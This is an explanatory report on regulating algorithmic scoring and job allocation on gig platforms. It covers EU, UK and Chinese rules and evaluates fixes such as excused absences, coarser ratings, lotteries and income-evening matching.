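Governments have softened the proposal. The member states' first compromise in the Council appeared to drop the change to automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), seems to let companies refuse access requests if they can show that the requester has an abusive intention, which is harder to prove than an unrelated purpose. A driver who wants to know why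 offers have stopped is hardly being abusive, even if a lawsuit might follow.

EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November, so the existing rules remain in force.

The package would also repeal the 2019 regulation that protects business users. Unless the final text keeps the relevant provisions, business users could have neither that protection nor the directive's right to review.

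### The UK and China

The UK is moving in the direction the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make most significant decisions without human involvement, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. Those conditions would not normally apply to a score based on missed shifts, even if illness caused the absences. The Act also says that when someone requests data, a company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search for it.

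China regulates performance targets directly. In July 2021, seven government agencies told food delivery platforms not to base performance requirements on the "strictest algorithm" and to set order numbers and punctuality rates at moderate levels. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 also require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when software schedules their work. Chinese regulators can therefore object that a delivery time is too short, while the EU directive mainly requires platforms to explain and evaluate it.

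Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, said in 2021 that it calculates each delivery time in four ways and gives the courier the longest. In 2025 it promised to end fines for late deliveries by the end of the year, after trials in which points replaced fines. Using points spares couriers an immediate loss of income, but if the points affect bonuses or order offers, they are a behavioral score, and late deliveries may still reduce a courier's income later. DiDi's best-known commitments concern the share of each fare it keeps, which affects how much a driver earns from a trip but not which driver is offered it.

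Company announcements are weak evidence that conditions improved. Independent researchers would need data on couriers' delivery offers, income and accidents from before and after a change, preferably from cities that introduced it at different times.

Most countries have no comparable rules. In June 2026, the International Labour Organization adopted a convention that could eventually change this in countries that ratify it. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026), however, criticizes some of the convention's language on automated decisions as vague.

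### Excusing absences

The most obvious fix after the Bologna and Palermo rulings is to stop counting protected absences. If a courier books 20 sessions and misses three, two of them through illness, attendance is 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. Excluding the two sessions missed through illness raises attendance to 17 out of 18, or 94 percent.

This doesn't help with scores that count work done. A courier who normally makes 120 deliveries in 28 days and is ill for seven of them will make about 90. The platform would have to divide the number of deliveries by the days the courier could work, which gives the same rate with or without the illness.

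To excuse absences, a platform may need to know who was ill, on strike or at a religious service. Couriers may not want to share this information, and the GDPR restricts its use. A separate office could check the evidence and tell the allocation system only that an absence is excused. But the Palermo judge held that strikers don't have to declare themselves at all.

The platform could instead ignore a fixed number of absences for everyone, without asking for reasons. Some couriers would use the allowance to sleep in. If no-shows rose from 5 to 10 percent, the platform would have to book about 106 couriers instead of 100 to have 95 turn up. That seems a modest increase, but an allowance of two sessions a month won't protect someone with a chronic illness who misses six.

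If the dispatch system separately predicts reliability from raw attendance records, an excused absence can keep that prediction low even after the courier's visible score recovers.

### Removing or capping inputs

Deleting a discriminatory input can increase the weight of those that remain. The Palermo court objected to three of the four components in Glovo's score. If the platform removed only contribution and high-demand slots and scaled up the other two to total 100 percent, the customer rating's weight in the Florence score would rise from 33 to 87 percent. A courier whose customers are prejudiced could then be worse off.

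A less drastic change is to cap the contribution score. If every courier who makes at least 60 deliveries in four weeks gets full marks, someone who usually makes 120 can be ill for two weeks without losing a point. The platform gives up some of its power to reward people for working more, and a part-time courier who makes 30 deliveries still gets only half marks.

Neither change affects predictions that the platform makes from the same records. When Deliveroo stopped using its statistics for booking, for example, that alone would not have removed any prediction from dispatch. The platform could also remove individual histories from dispatch. In the simulation based on Lyft's data, sending each request to several drivers more than made up for the loss of those histories, as long as drivers remained willing to accept.

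### Coarser ratings

A platform can collect ratings on a simpler scale, which greatly reduced the racial gap at the home-services company, or it can use the existing ratings more cautiously. Worker B in the earlier example averaged 4.72 stars over 100 ratings and lost half their jobs for falling below 4.75. Chance alone can easily move an average of that many ratings by 0.1 stars either way. If the platform reduced a worker's offers only when the average was clearly below the cutoff, B would keep all 30 jobs.

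This caution lets mediocre workers keep their priority for longer. The platform could need several hundred ratings to be confident that someone whose work deserves 4.70 stars belongs below the line. Caution also doesn't remove prejudice. With enough ratings, even a small bias becomes statistically clear, and the platform would attribute it to the worker.

Coarser ratings help with allocation only if the matching algorithm uses them. A company could show workers three broad bands while still ranking them internally by an average rating with two decimal places.

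### Lotteries and rotation

A platform could replace the ranking used for slot booking with a lottery. It could also divide couriers into three groups that take weekly turns booking first. Under either system, a courier who was ill last month would have the same chance as everyone else.

The platform loses a way to reward couriers for working busy evenings and would probably have to pay more for those hours. It could require a minimum attendance record to enter the lottery, but would need to make the same allowance for illness and strikes.

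In dispatch, a lottery among all available drivers would make customers wait much longer, but one limited to drivers who are almost equally close adds little to the wait. If two drivers are three and four minutes away, choosing between them at random adds half a minute to the average wait compared with always sending the closer one.

Lotteries are unusually easy to check from outside, because workers can detect a problem from their own records without knowing the platform's formula. Suppose 100 union members compare their records from 26 weekly lotteries, in which each member had a one-in-three chance of being in the first booking group. They would expect about 867 placements in that group. If they got only 780, or 30 percent, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

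A fair lottery can still leave couriers with unequal access. If every attractive slot is on Friday night or Saturday, an early place in the queue is less useful to a courier who keeps the Sabbath.

### Matching that evens out income

In *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (2019), Sühr, Biega and colleagues analyzed job assignments at a major taxi company and found considerable inequality in drivers' incomes. They proposed that drivers should, over time, earn in proportion to the hours they are active. Because no single match has to be fair, the platform can help a driver when this disadvantages customers only slightly.

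A simplified version of their objective, with waiting time representing the customers' side, is:

```
minimize   Σ x_ij · [ λ · |D − (d_i + g_ij)| + (1 − λ) · t_ij ]
```

Here d_i is driver i's hourly income so far, g_ij is how much ride j would raise it, D is the highest hourly income of any driver, and t_ij is the customer's wait in minutes. The platform chooses λ between 0 and 1, where 0 counts only waiting time and 1 counts only drivers' income.

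Suppose driver A has earned £16 an hour, the highest in the fleet, and driver B £12. One ride would raise a driver's hourly average by £2 and another by £1. If A gets the better ride, the two income terms are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, and the customers wait 7 minutes in total. If B gets it, the income terms add up to 3, but the customers wait 11 minutes. The platform gives B the better ride only if λ is above two thirds. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much longer customers should wait to make pay more equal.

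Distributing income more equally may not make service much worse in practice. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *FairFoody*, tested a related method on data from a food delivery platform in three large Indian cities. In the best result, it distributed income 10 times more equally than the methods they compared it with, and they report minimal impact on customers' experience. Workers who knew the rule might behave differently.

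A platform that tries to even out drivers' hourly income would send better rides to a driver who stays online but refuses most offers, because that driver earns little per hour. To prevent this, the platform could subtract the time drivers spend refusing offers, but its measure of fairness would then include something like an acceptance rate, which is another behavioral score. Workers would need to see how the platform calculated it.

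### Gaming, fraud and service quality

Platforms object that people would manipulate scoring rules if they were published. The objection is reasonable for fraud detection, where a dishonest driver who knows the limit is four suspicious cancellations can stop at three. It is much weaker for reliability scores. Uber and DoorDash already publish acceptance and completion thresholds for some of their tiers, apparently because they want workers to respond to them.

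Fraud also makes equal treatment harder. According to the directive's recitals, some people rent out delivery accounts to undocumented migrants or minors. In a lottery, someone who controls ten accounts has ten chances. A platform therefore needs reliable identity checks before it replaces scores with random priority, and those checks require personal data too.

Foodinho's figures suggest that companies could afford to have people make decisions about accounts. Its system imposed 53,861 temporary blocks in 2022. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 4,500 hours, the work of two to three full-time employees, at a company with more than 36,000 couriers. Spending fifteen minutes on each would have taken seven or eight employees. Companies may also object that human decisions are too slow, which is a better argument than expense, since a dangerous driver could pick up another passenger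 while a case waits for review.

The objection that corrections harm service quality applies to some corrections more than others. Customers will hardly notice if a platform excuses a few of a worker's absences, but they will notice if it ignores distance when assigning jobs. A company can measure the effect on service by introducing a correction in some cities or weeks and not in others, as Lyft did with its matching algorithm. It should report how the trial affected workers' job offers and income as well as customers' waiting times.

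An inspector can test whether a repair has reached the allocation system and not just the app:

| Repair | Test |
|---|---|
| Excused absences | Add an excused absence to a test account and check whether any score or prediction changes |
| Removed or capped input | Change that input in a copy of the system and check whether the matching weights change |
| Coarser ratings | Give two test accounts different averages within the same band and compare their offers |
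| Lottery or rotation | Compare how often different groups of workers come first |
| Evened-out income | Compare hourly income, including unpaid waiting, before and after the change |
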